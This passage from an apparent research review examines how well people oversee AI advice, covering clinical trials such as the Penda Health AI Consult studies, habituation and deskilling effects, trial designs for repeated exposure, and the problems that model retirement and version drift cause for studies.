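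Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's judgments usually reduced misses, but the prevalence effect remained. In one experiment where 10% of the images were targets, the typical person missed more than half of them, and pooling raised the miss rate. For example, if five reviewers each independently miss 60% of errors, a majority vote will miss 68%. Letting any one reviewer stop an output would cut that to 8%, but would cause many more false rejections.

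Changing the order of work may help more. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports an experiment in which cancers were rare and some participants searched each mammogram before seeing the areas a computer had marked. They missed fewer cancers overall than participants who saw the marks immediately, and raised no more false alarms. This is better evidence for letting the human go first than the diagnosis trials offered, because the experiment measured both missed cancers and false alarms. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) found that a strong warning about the computer's mistakes also reduced over-reliance, including when cancers were rarer, while a milder warning had no effect.

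### Do people do better in a test or at work?

Evans and colleagues found that radiologists caught more cancers in a test than at work, but other comparisons have had conflicting results. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms in a laboratory that they or their colleagues had already read in the clinic. The radiologists did significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and they differed less from one another.

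Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found that expert readers' test results matched their clinical work reasonably well. Ten readers each reread about 200 mammograms from their own past work. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their new readings agreed with the old ones at 0.69 to 0.73, not far below the 0.77 that another group reached by reading the same set twice under identical conditions. Readers in two earlier studies did better in the clinic than on the test, but Soh and colleagues point out that the clinic had also given them computer aids or extra images that the test left out.

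The readers seemed to find somewhat more cancers in the test, but the researchers' choice of images could explain this. Up to half of the cancers in each set were ones the same reader had missed the first time. Some of those misses were probably bad luck, so a second reading would find some of those cancers in any setting.

A written case differs from practice far more than a mammogram on a laboratory screen does. The best check on written cases uses standardized patients, healthy people trained to describe the same symptoms to many doctors without revealing that they are part of a study. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) describes two studies that sent such patients to clinics to report a persistent cough and fever. Weeks later, researchers gave the same health workers the same case as a vignette. In China,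 the health workers ordered a chest X-ray or sputum test 47 percentage points more often for the vignette than for the standardized patient. In Delhi, the gap was 62 points.

*Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* reports that village and township doctors managed 81% of the vignettes correctly, 45 percentage points more than with the visitors (interval 37 to 53). These doctors mostly knew what to do but often didn't do it, which researchers call the know-do gap.

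For oversight, a good score on vignettes therefore shows what a reviewer can do at best. A comparison between two groups can still hold, because if everyone does 45 points worse in practice, the difference between the groups stays the same. Whether everyone drops equally depends on why people do worse. An AI that supplies missing knowledge could help a lot on vignettes, where only knowledge counts, and very little in a clinic where doctors already know the answer but lack the time or motivation to act on it.

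### The Penda Health trial

In a trial in Kenya, clinicians used AI while treating real patients at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine. While an officer fills in a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends the entries to GPT-4o and shows a green light if the AI finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. The AI checks the officer's work, but the officer also oversees the AI, because she makes the final decision and can ignore any alert.

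*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool in 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which officers had used AI.

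Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients analyzed in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 means that failure was less likely with AI, so the adjusted result favors AI, while the raw percentages slightly favor working without it. Neither is clear evidence of a difference.

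### How can the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions?

This can happen when the two groups see patients in different places. Take two invented clinics, one of which has much sicker patients:

| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
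| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The AI lowers the failure rate in both clinics, but the combined failure rate is higher with AI. This happens because most of the AI group's patients come from the clinic where treatment fails more often. An adjusted analysis compares patients within each clinic, so it finds the benefit.

The real trial had imbalances of this kind. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, officers with AI saw 90 and those without it saw 585. Random assignment of 103 officers can easily produce such differences, even with thousands of patients. The statistical model also accounted for differences between officers, which keeps one busy officer with many failures from dominating the result. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, so the uneven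 split between clinics is a likely but unconfirmed cause.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it accounts for differences between the groups. But the benefit appears only after adjustment, and its interval includes zero effect, so it is weak evidence that the AI helped patients. In absolute terms, the interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions.

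### Why did clinicians neglect good advice?

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and didn't follow it in 23.2%. The panel found 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified.

Officers rejected 232 alerts outright, which accounts for at most a third of the 716 unjustified responses. The remaining responses, at least 484, came from officers who had followed the advice at least in part but had apparently left out something that the panel considered important. Officers also rejected at least 150 of the 918 sound alerts, even if the 232 rejections included every alert that the panel didn't rate as sound. That is a false rejection rate of at least 16%.

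The panel may have judged the officers too harshly, since it didn't see the patients. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, surveyed clinicians who had used the same tool a few months before. One complained that the tool showed red for injections even after they had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

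Doctors in the vignette trials followed bad advice too readily, while clinicians at Penda neglected good advice. The rates at which they followed advice aren't directly comparable, because a red alert appears only when the AI flags a problem with something the clinician has done, whereas doctors in a vignette trial may already agree with the AI.

Even so, the contrast may arise because accepting advice takes more effort in the clinic than in a vignette. In most vignettes, the AI's answer is there from the start, and adopting it saves work. At Penda, the officer has already made a plan when the alert appears, and acting on it means asking more questions, ordering another test or changing a prescription. Korom and colleagues found in early testing that alerts often came after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient, when it was awkward to take it back. People who always choose the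 easier option would rely on AI too much in a vignette and too little in a clinic, even if they trusted it equally in both. A trial could test this by randomizing whether officers see the same advice before or after they write a plan.

If this explanation is right, a hospital could make matters worse by basing its training on vignette research. A course on the dangers of trusting AI might help doctors who accept whatever the AI suggests, but Penda's officers already ignored a lot of good advice, and such a course could lead them to ignore more.

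### What did the earlier Penda study do differently?

In July 2025, Korom and colleagues had reported much better results for AI Consult. Their study covered 39,849 visits, and clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda called this a quality-improvement study, but it too assigned clinicians at random, so a lack of randomization can't explain why its results look better.

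| | Earlier study | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January 30 to April 18, 2025 | April 22 to July 16, 2025 |
| Random assignment | Half of the clinicians in each clinic | 103 officers across 16 clinics |
| Encouragement to use the AI | Coaching, peer champions and personal scores | No added incentives |
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in visit records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
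| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors | No significant difference |
| Funding | OpenAI, which also took part in the analysis | Gates Foundation |

The most important difference between the studies is what they measured. In the earlier study, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. That study also tracked how patients fared, and found no clear benefit there either. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, but the difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer the call. The later trial also found better records. With AI, the odds that reviewers would rate the diagnosis as appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. The two studies therefore largely agree when the same kinds of results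 are compared.

Encouragement probably mattered too. In the first month, when Penda trained clinicians but didn't press them to use the tool, they left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as the control group would have. Penda then started weekly coaching and showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues, and the share fell to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% afterwards. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also made the tool faster and improved its instructions during the first month.

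The earlier study may also have affected the later trial. It ended four days before the trial began, in the same chain of clinics, so some officers in the trial's control group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. During the earlier study, the share of visits in which the AI group triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning what triggered red alerts. If they remembered this after losing access, the trial's control group performed better than clinicians who had never used the tool, and the difference between the trial's groups was smaller than it would otherwise have been.

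### Better records or healthier patients?

A process measure records what clinicians did, such as whether they ordered the right test, while an outcome measure records what happened to the patient. Researchers often rely on process measures because they change more easily and can be studied with fewer patients, but a better process doesn't always lead to a better outcome.

Records are a particularly doubtful measure of the care process when the AI being tested also reads them. AI Consult responds only to what the clinician has typed or left out, so it encourages fuller notes. By the end of the earlier study, notes had a median length of about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other group. The largest improvement was a 32% drop in history-taking errors. A clinician who asks about chest pain but doesn't write it down looks negligent to a rater. If an alert prompts the clinician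 to add it, the rating improves even though the patient's care hasn't changed. In the later trial, officers could also copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record, so reviewers may sometimes have been grading the AI's own text.

But even real improvements in care may barely change outcomes in a clinic like Penda's. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, points out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment. Going by the earlier study's results, raters found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without AI, yet treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the trial's control group. Even if every one of those failures came from a diagnostic error, preventing 16% of the errors would prevent only about three failures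 per 1,000 patients, which is well within the trial's range of 13 fewer to one more. The better records are therefore compatible with the lack of a measurable benefit to patients.

Outcome measures can also mislead. In the earlier study, patients whose clinician prescribed an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate drugs (12.3%). Some patients evidently wanted a prescription and went elsewhere when they didn't get one. If a trial counted visits to other clinics as failures, an AI could score worse for persuading officers not to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics.

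A trial of oversight in a real clinic would therefore ideally record whether the AI was right, how the clinician responded, whether the treatment changed and how the patient fared. To measure how often clinicians catch errors, researchers could plant a few known errors in the normal workload, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, provided that someone stops each one before it affects a patient. The clinicians would then face errors about as rarely as they normally do, with real patients waiting.

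## Do the effects last once people are used to the system?

Most of the trials described above took each participant a few hours at most, though the later trial at Penda Health ran for almost three months. People who oversee AI at work may do so for years, and their performance can change as they get used to the system.

New users may pay extra attention because the system is new, and this novelty effect wears off. Automation bias can grow with use, since a radiologist who has seen the AI get a hundred scans right has less reason to check the next one closely. Alert fatigue develops when a system raises so many unhelpful alerts that people stop responding to any of them. At Penda, where the AI raised the alerts, fatigue would lead officers to reject more good advice. When software warns reviewers about likely AI mistakes, fatigue lowers the catch rate.

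Oversight can improve over time as people learn where a system tends to fail and when to trust it. Over a longer period, though, they may lose the skills they need to check the AI, because it now does the work that kept them in practice.

A one-hour study can detect fast changes, such as people reacting less to the tenth warning than to the first, trusting the AI less after they see errors, or learning less about an unfamiliar task when AI helps them with it. It can't detect the loss of a skill built up over years, or complacency that takes months of good AI performance to develop. If every participant is a new user, it also can't measure how much of an effect is due to novelty.

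### Four effects instead of one

Wang and Baiocchi (2026) propose in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that trials estimate four separate effects of AI assistance. In the twelfth week of a hypothetical trial, doctors who have never had the AI make 70 correct decisions per 100. Those who get it for the first time that week make 78, and those who have had it all along make 74. Doctors who had it for eleven weeks and have just lost it make 66.

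| Effect | Comparison | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against never assisted | 78 − 70 = +8 |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | 74 − 78 = −4 |
| Global | Long use against never assisted | 74 − 70 = +4 |
| Skilling | Assistance withdrawn against never assisted | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, here 8 − 4 = 4. A hospital needs this figure when deciding whether to adopt the AI permanently. A one-hour trial comes closer to measuring the immediate effect, which in this example is twice as large.

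The example also shows why a hospital shouldn't estimate the AI's value by switching it off for a week. Its doctors would drop from 74 correct decisions to 66, but half of that 8-point drop would occur only because they had become worse at working without the AI.

All four comparisons use results from the same week. If the researchers compared the doctors' twelfth week with their first, they could mistake a change in the patients, or in the doctors' general experience, for habituation. Suppose the immediate effect was +10 in the first week, and by week twelve the AI's benefit has fallen to 4. Habituation accounts for 4 of the 6 points lost. The other 2 come from the fall in the immediate effect from 10 to 8, perhaps because the doctors have improved at the task and have less to gain from help.

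Whether the effects are positive or negative can suggest what to change. If the AI does harm at first but helps later, Wang and Baiocchi suggest letting people practice before they use it on real cases, or making the display easier to learn. If it helps at first and the benefit fades, they suggest refresher training, or showing the advice only in cases where it is likely to help. But a negative habituation effect doesn't show whether people have begun to accept all of the AI's advice or to ignore it all, and those problems need different training. A trial can distinguish them by reporting the catch rate and the false rejection rate for new and long-term users.

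Reporting both rates also guards against a more serious mistake, which is to treat a positive habituation effect as proof that oversight has improved. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of yes-or-no decisions, and people agree with it equally often whether it is right or wrong. New users agree 70% of the time and long-term users 90%:

| | New users | Long-term users |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 66% | 82% |
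| Catch rate | 30% | 10% |
| False rejection rate | 30% | 10% |

Accuracy rises by 16 points because people follow a good system more often, but they catch only a third as many of its errors. The signal detection measure *d′* is zero for both groups, so the long-term users are no better at telling when the AI is wrong.

### Why is randomizing case by case a problem?

A trial that randomizes cases rather than people gives a biased estimate if using the AI on one case changes how a person handles the next.

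In the example with the doctors, if a coin flip decides whether the AI is available for each case, every doctor will become half accustomed to it. If half the exposure has half the effect, they will make 76 correct decisions per 100 with the AI, instead of the 74 they would make if they always had it. Without the AI they will make 68, instead of the 70 they would make if they had never used it. The measured benefit will be 8 points, when adopting the AI would bring only 4. This happens even though the coin flips are fair, because no doctor in the trial works under either of the conditions the hospital wants to compare.

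The bias can also go the other way. In the yes-or-no example, people who see the AI's advice half the time would end up agreeing with it 80% of the time when they see it, instead of 90%. Their accuracy with the AI would be 74%, so the trial would understate the AI's eventual benefit by 8 points. It would also measure a catch rate of 20%, twice what it would be after full adoption.

In the three models of drift that Wang and Baiocchi analyze (growing automation bias, alert fatigue and learning when to trust the AI), the bias in the average global effect grows as the trial gets longer, so adding more cases per person doesn't remove it. An earlier analysis of the Dane County bail trial, which randomized case by case, found no sign that the judge's decisions carried over from one case to the next, but its test may have been too weak to detect this.

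Few researchers check whether effects change over time. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials, published between January 2023 and June 2026, in which people used an algorithm's advice more than once. Only 51 of them (19%) examined whether the effect changed with use or persisted after the advice stopped. The count is approximate because an AI tool extracted the data and one of the researchers checked it, correcting the tool's answer on this point 36 times. In addition, 21 of the 274 trials did not randomly assign participants, because everyone did each task first without the algorithm and then with it.

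### The stepped double wedge design

The simplest way to avoid the bias is to randomize people instead of cases, so that some always have the AI and others never do. This design measures the global effect but can't separate it into immediate and habituation effects, and it can't measure the skilling effect because nobody loses the AI. Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design, which measures all four effects by also having people start and stop using the AI at different times.

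With 20 people and five periods, their formula for dividing people among the groups gives roughly this schedule:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never assisted | – | – | – | – | – | 3 |
| Always assisted | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | 2 or 3 |
| Staggered starts (example: period 3) | – | – | AI | AI | AI | 8 or 9 over four starting times |
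| Staggered stops (example: period 3) | AI | AI | – | – | – | 6 over four stopping times |

The trial runs as follows:

1. Researchers randomly assign each person to one of the ten schedules: never, always, four starting times and four stopping times.
2. In each period from the second on, they compare people who have just started with people who have not yet had the AI, which gives the immediate effect.
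3. They compare people who have had the AI since the beginning with those who have just started, which gives the habituation effect.
4. They compare people who have had the AI since the beginning with those who have not yet had it, which gives the global effect.
5. They compare people who have just lost the AI with those who have not yet had it, which gives the skilling effect.

Every comparison is between randomly assigned groups over the same period, so a busy month or a change in the patients affects both groups equally.

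However, this design needs many more people. With 20 doctors, only about two start using the AI in each period, so one unusually careful doctor could determine the entire estimate of the immediate effect. By the fifth period, only five or six of the 20 contribute to the estimate of the global effect, whereas all 20 would in a trial that simply compared always using the AI with never using it.

Wang and Baiocchi simulated how large a trial must be before the double wedge estimates the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomization does. In their model of growing automation bias, it took about 175 people if full exposure made them 20 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI, about 830 for a 10-point increase, and about 3,700 for a 5-point increase. The median trial in their review had 89 people, who made a median of 28 decisions each. Most research teams therefore can't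 run a large enough double wedge trial, but case-by-case randomization can't separate the four effects without further assumptions, however many people take part.

A smaller trial could leave out the staggered stops, but it would no longer measure the skilling effect. An even simpler version would randomly assign half the reviewers to start in January and half in June, then compare their catch rates in June. That would measure habituation, which matters most to a company that has already decided to keep its AI.

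The design also assumes that people in different groups don't influence each other. If they do, researchers may have to randomize whole departments, which again requires more people. Finally, it assumes that the AI stays the same throughout the trial and recommends a single decision, so a chatbot that writes long answers and adapts to each user doesn't fit the framework well.

### Do people tune out warnings?

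The clearest evidence on habituation comes from computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain imaging and eye tracking and found that people paid less and less attention to security warnings over a five-day workweek. Participants' attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. People heeded the warnings much less by the end. When the warnings kept changing their appearance, for example with a new color or a small animation, the decline was much slower. Only the comparison between the two kinds of warning was experimental. The decline was measured by comparing earlier weeks with later ones, so something besides habituation may have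 contributed to it.

These results are relevant to oversight because developers who supervise coding agents also see a stream of similar permission requests. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people saw the same message repeatedly in quick succession before its content changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. An engineer who has approved fifty harmless commands could similarly miss a dangerous one.

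Short studies may detect this kind of drift better than one might expect. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, found that the pattern seen in single sessions also appeared across a workweek, and concluded that single-session studies are valid proxies for longer ones. That supports using a one-hour study to choose between two warning designs, but it doesn't show how well either would work after a year, or how strong habituation will be when warnings arrive a few times a week instead of dozens of times an hour.

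The cues trial by Qazi and colleagues, for example, covered only six cases, so the benefit may shrink once physicians have seen the colored signals many times.

### Do people learn when to trust the AI?

If people learn from an AI's mistakes, their oversight should improve with practice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study of this with 59 nurses and nine physicians. In one session, each participant read 21 vignettes, accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation for each, and rated their trust in that recommendation on a seven-point scale. The AI was wrong in 11 of the vignettes, and participants learned after every one whether it had been right.

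The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two series of cases. In series A, trust fell by 0.056 points per case, or about 1.1 points from the first case to the last. In series B, trust didn't measurably change. The two series differed in their cases, the position of some wrong recommendations, and whether there was a time limit, so the study can't show which of these explains the different results. The change over time is not a randomized comparison, because everyone in a series saw the same cases in the same order.

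Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones, and there is little sign that they improved with practice. They accepted the first wrong recommendation 41% of the time and the ten later ones 51% of the time, though the later cases may have been harder. The gap in trust between correct and wrong recommendations didn't clearly widen either.

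This is discouraging because the immediate feedback made the conditions for learning unusually good. But 21 cases may be too few to learn from, and many of the nurses may not have known enough about diagnosis to see why a recommendation was wrong.

### Do doctors lose the skill to work without AI?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to help spot polyps. From then on, the centers used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

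Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and nobody randomized when the doctors began using AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. One possible cause is the doctors' workload. Examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, even excluding the first 100 at each center after the AI arrived, and busier doctors may search less carefully. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

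The drop may also matter less for patients than it first appears. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination was 0.062 before and 0.063 after, so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. But these growths are rare, and the data can't rule out a change of almost half in either direction.

If the AI did cause the decline, any trial in these centers that compared days with AI to days without it would overestimate the AI's benefit, because on the days without AI the doctors would do worse than doctors who had never used it. Case-by-case randomization has the same bias.

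A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
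| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after losing the AI differed significantly from their results before they had it. But this study wasn't randomized either, since every doctor went through the three phases in the same order. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and the extra practice could easily hide a loss of skill.

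Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The decline may therefore be a lapse in attention that ends once doctors know they have to rely on themselves. The choice of measure could also explain the difference. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing very small polyps, a study that counted only polyps of 5 millimeters or more would not have detected most of the decline.

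A third study, which Pedersen and colleagues describe, followed doctors for three years and found that their detection rates without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But the study, like the Norwegian one, can't separate the effect of AI from that of years of practice.

Clinics could settle the question at fairly low cost by randomizing the order in which their doctors get the AI, since many would introduce it gradually anyway. On days without AI, they could then compare doctors who had used it for six months with colleagues who were still waiting for it.

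### What happens to skills in short randomized trials?

The randomized evidence on skills comes mostly from short experiments that test whether people learn something new rather than whether they lose what they already know. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a trial from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The session took about an hour.

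The developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (*p* = 0.010). In Anthropic's summary, the averages were 50% with AI and 67% without. Developers took about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The most worrying result for oversight is that the gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. But the researchers hadn't planned to compare question types, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall difference.

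How people used the AI may matter more than whether they used it. Four developers who had the AI write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. But the developers chose these approaches themselves, and those who asked about concepts may already have been more interested in learning. A company could test the effect of the approach by randomly assigning new engineers to an assistant that writes code or one that only explains it.

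The trial compared people who learned a library with AI to people who learned it without AI, and tested their knowledge only minutes later, so it doesn't show that experienced engineers forget how to debug. The result may also depend on the task, since the law students in the Minnesota trial did no worse on comprehension questions after using Gemini.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a skilling effect as Wang and Baiocchi define it. In the first experiment, a randomly chosen group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had never had it.

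Much of that 17-point gap may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, where weak participants could get answers from GPT-5. The second experiment fixed this by testing participants before the AI was available. The gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%) but was still statistically significant.

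Even those six points may not reflect a loss of skill. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, and some may have lost interest once they no longer had the AI. The distinction matters for oversight because a hospital can motivate a doctor more quickly than it can retrain one.

Experiments that let people choose whether to use AI are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86. The researchers randomized how much the help cost but not who used it, so those who asked may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with.

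Larger datasets don't yet provide the missing evidence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of real AI use can contain millions of observations but don't measure what people learned, while the experiments that do measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

The trial with patent lawyers is a rare exception to the short experiments. It lasted three months, randomized experienced professionals, and later took the AI away. The senior lawyers who had used the AI still produced better work without it, so they had gained skill. But the trial doesn't show whether they had also become better at catching the AI's mistakes.

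## How long does a result stay valid when the models keep changing?

A trial long enough to measure habituation may outlast the AI it tests. Researchers also need time to analyze and publish their results, and meanwhile companies release new models and withdraw old ones. The table shows what had happened to the models in five trials by the time the results came out. Four of the trials appear in earlier sections. The fifth, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), tested whether physicians change their decisions about a patient with chest pain after reading GPT-4's advice.

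| Trial | AI model | Data collected | Published | Model still on offer at publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians and chest pain | GPT-4 in ChatGPT | 2023 | March 2025 | In name, but its answers had changed by May 2024 |
| Law students | o1-preview (and Vincent AI) | Before August 2025 | 2026 | No, retired in July 2025 |
| METR's first trial | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February to June 2025 | 2025 | 3.7 Sonnet was, until February 2026 |
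| Physicians and planted errors | GPT-4o | Summer 2025 | 2026 | Yes, for developers |
| Penda Health, later trial | GPT-4o | April to July 2025 | 2026 | Yes, for developers |

The retirement date for o1-preview comes from Microsoft's *Legacy models* and applies to the Azure cloud service. The date for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

A model can also be out of date while it is still available. In the year the Penda trial came out, other researchers were already testing physicians with GPT-5.2. The Penda researchers call their result a temporal benchmark, which is fair, since it records what one model did in one chain of clinics in 2025. Newer models can change the direction of an effect as well as its size. METR's estimate for its returning developers changed from a slowdown to a speedup within a year, although the later figure is unreliable. Law students gained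 more from o1-preview than an earlier group had from GPT-4.

Four models that Anthropic retired in 2026 had lasted between 12 and 25 months, judging by the dates in their full names. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice, so a three-month trial could lose its model partway through, even if no retirement had been announced when the trial began. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows six months' notice for a group of audio models in 2026.

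Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers then lose models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has promised to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and hopes to offer past models again one day. Until then, nobody outside the company can repeat METR's first trial with the model that the developers in the trial used.

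### When the same prompt stops giving the same answer

A model can also change while its name stays the same, as the chest-pain trial shows. Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor describing symptoms and answered four questions about what to do. After each answer, they got GPT-4's advice and could revise their answer. For the first two questions, everyone saw the same stored advice, which the researchers had generated in April 2023. For the other two, the physicians used ChatGPT themselves.

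Their scores rose by about 18 percentage points. This was a before-and-after comparison, because the researchers randomized only whether the actor was a white man or a Black woman.

Many of the gains came from the first question, which asked where to send the patient. The right answer was the emergency department, which was also GPT-4's stored advice. Only 12% of the physicians chose it unaided, while 62% chose an urgent stress test within two or three days. The researchers repeated their prompts until August 2023, and the recommendations stayed much the same, though the wording varied. When they tried again in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test.

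Asked the same question a year later, ChatGPT made the mistake that most of the physicians had made on their own. A physician who read this later advice might have taken it as confirmation, so the 18-point gain may not hold for someone who asked then. The researchers don't report how often the answer changed. Some of the difference could be random variation, though the researchers hadn't seen any in 2023.

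Drift also makes it harder to combine studies. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) objects to a meta-analysis of language models in mental health that pooled four studies under the name "GPT-4". OpenAI released several versions under that name that behaved differently. On a test of identifying prime numbers, accuracy fell from 84% with the March 2023 version to 51% with the June version. Zhang argues that the pooled estimate therefore doesn't describe any single system a clinician could use.

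Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), responding for the meta-analysis in *Authors' Reply*, agree that one model name can cover different versions. They point out that treatments in a meta-analysis are rarely identical, and say they recorded versions and test dates where the original studies gave them. Both points are reasonable, but a model, unlike a drug, can change after the trial ends.

### What happens when a model changes during a trial?

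In July and August 2025, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running studies of how access to a language model changes what people can do (*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). One researcher was planning a cybersecurity experiment with public models that could run code and install software tools. Later, what was supposedly the same model began refusing more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

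If the AI model is updated during a trial and everyone in the AI group gets the update on the same day, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but the result is an average over two versions. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the old version's errors and 40% of the new one's, and the update arrives halfway through. The measured catch rate will be 55%, which is wrong for both versions. If some participants get the update earlier than others, differences between versions can also be mistaken for differences between people or between ways of overseeing the AI.

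The interviewees also said that finished studies are hard to update. Researchers can rerun a benchmark, which tests the AI alone, on a new model, but repeating a trial requires new participants. One interviewee imagined a journal's reviewers asking why the team hadn't tried some other model, even though that would have meant recruiting another group.

People change as well. Another interviewee said that the same participants would probably perform differently six months later because they would be more used to language models. If a repeated trial gives a different result, the cause could be a change in the model, the people or both.

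These interviews show what problems researchers run into but not how common they are. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts, and only one of the 16 who took part worked at an AI company.

### What should researchers report about versions?

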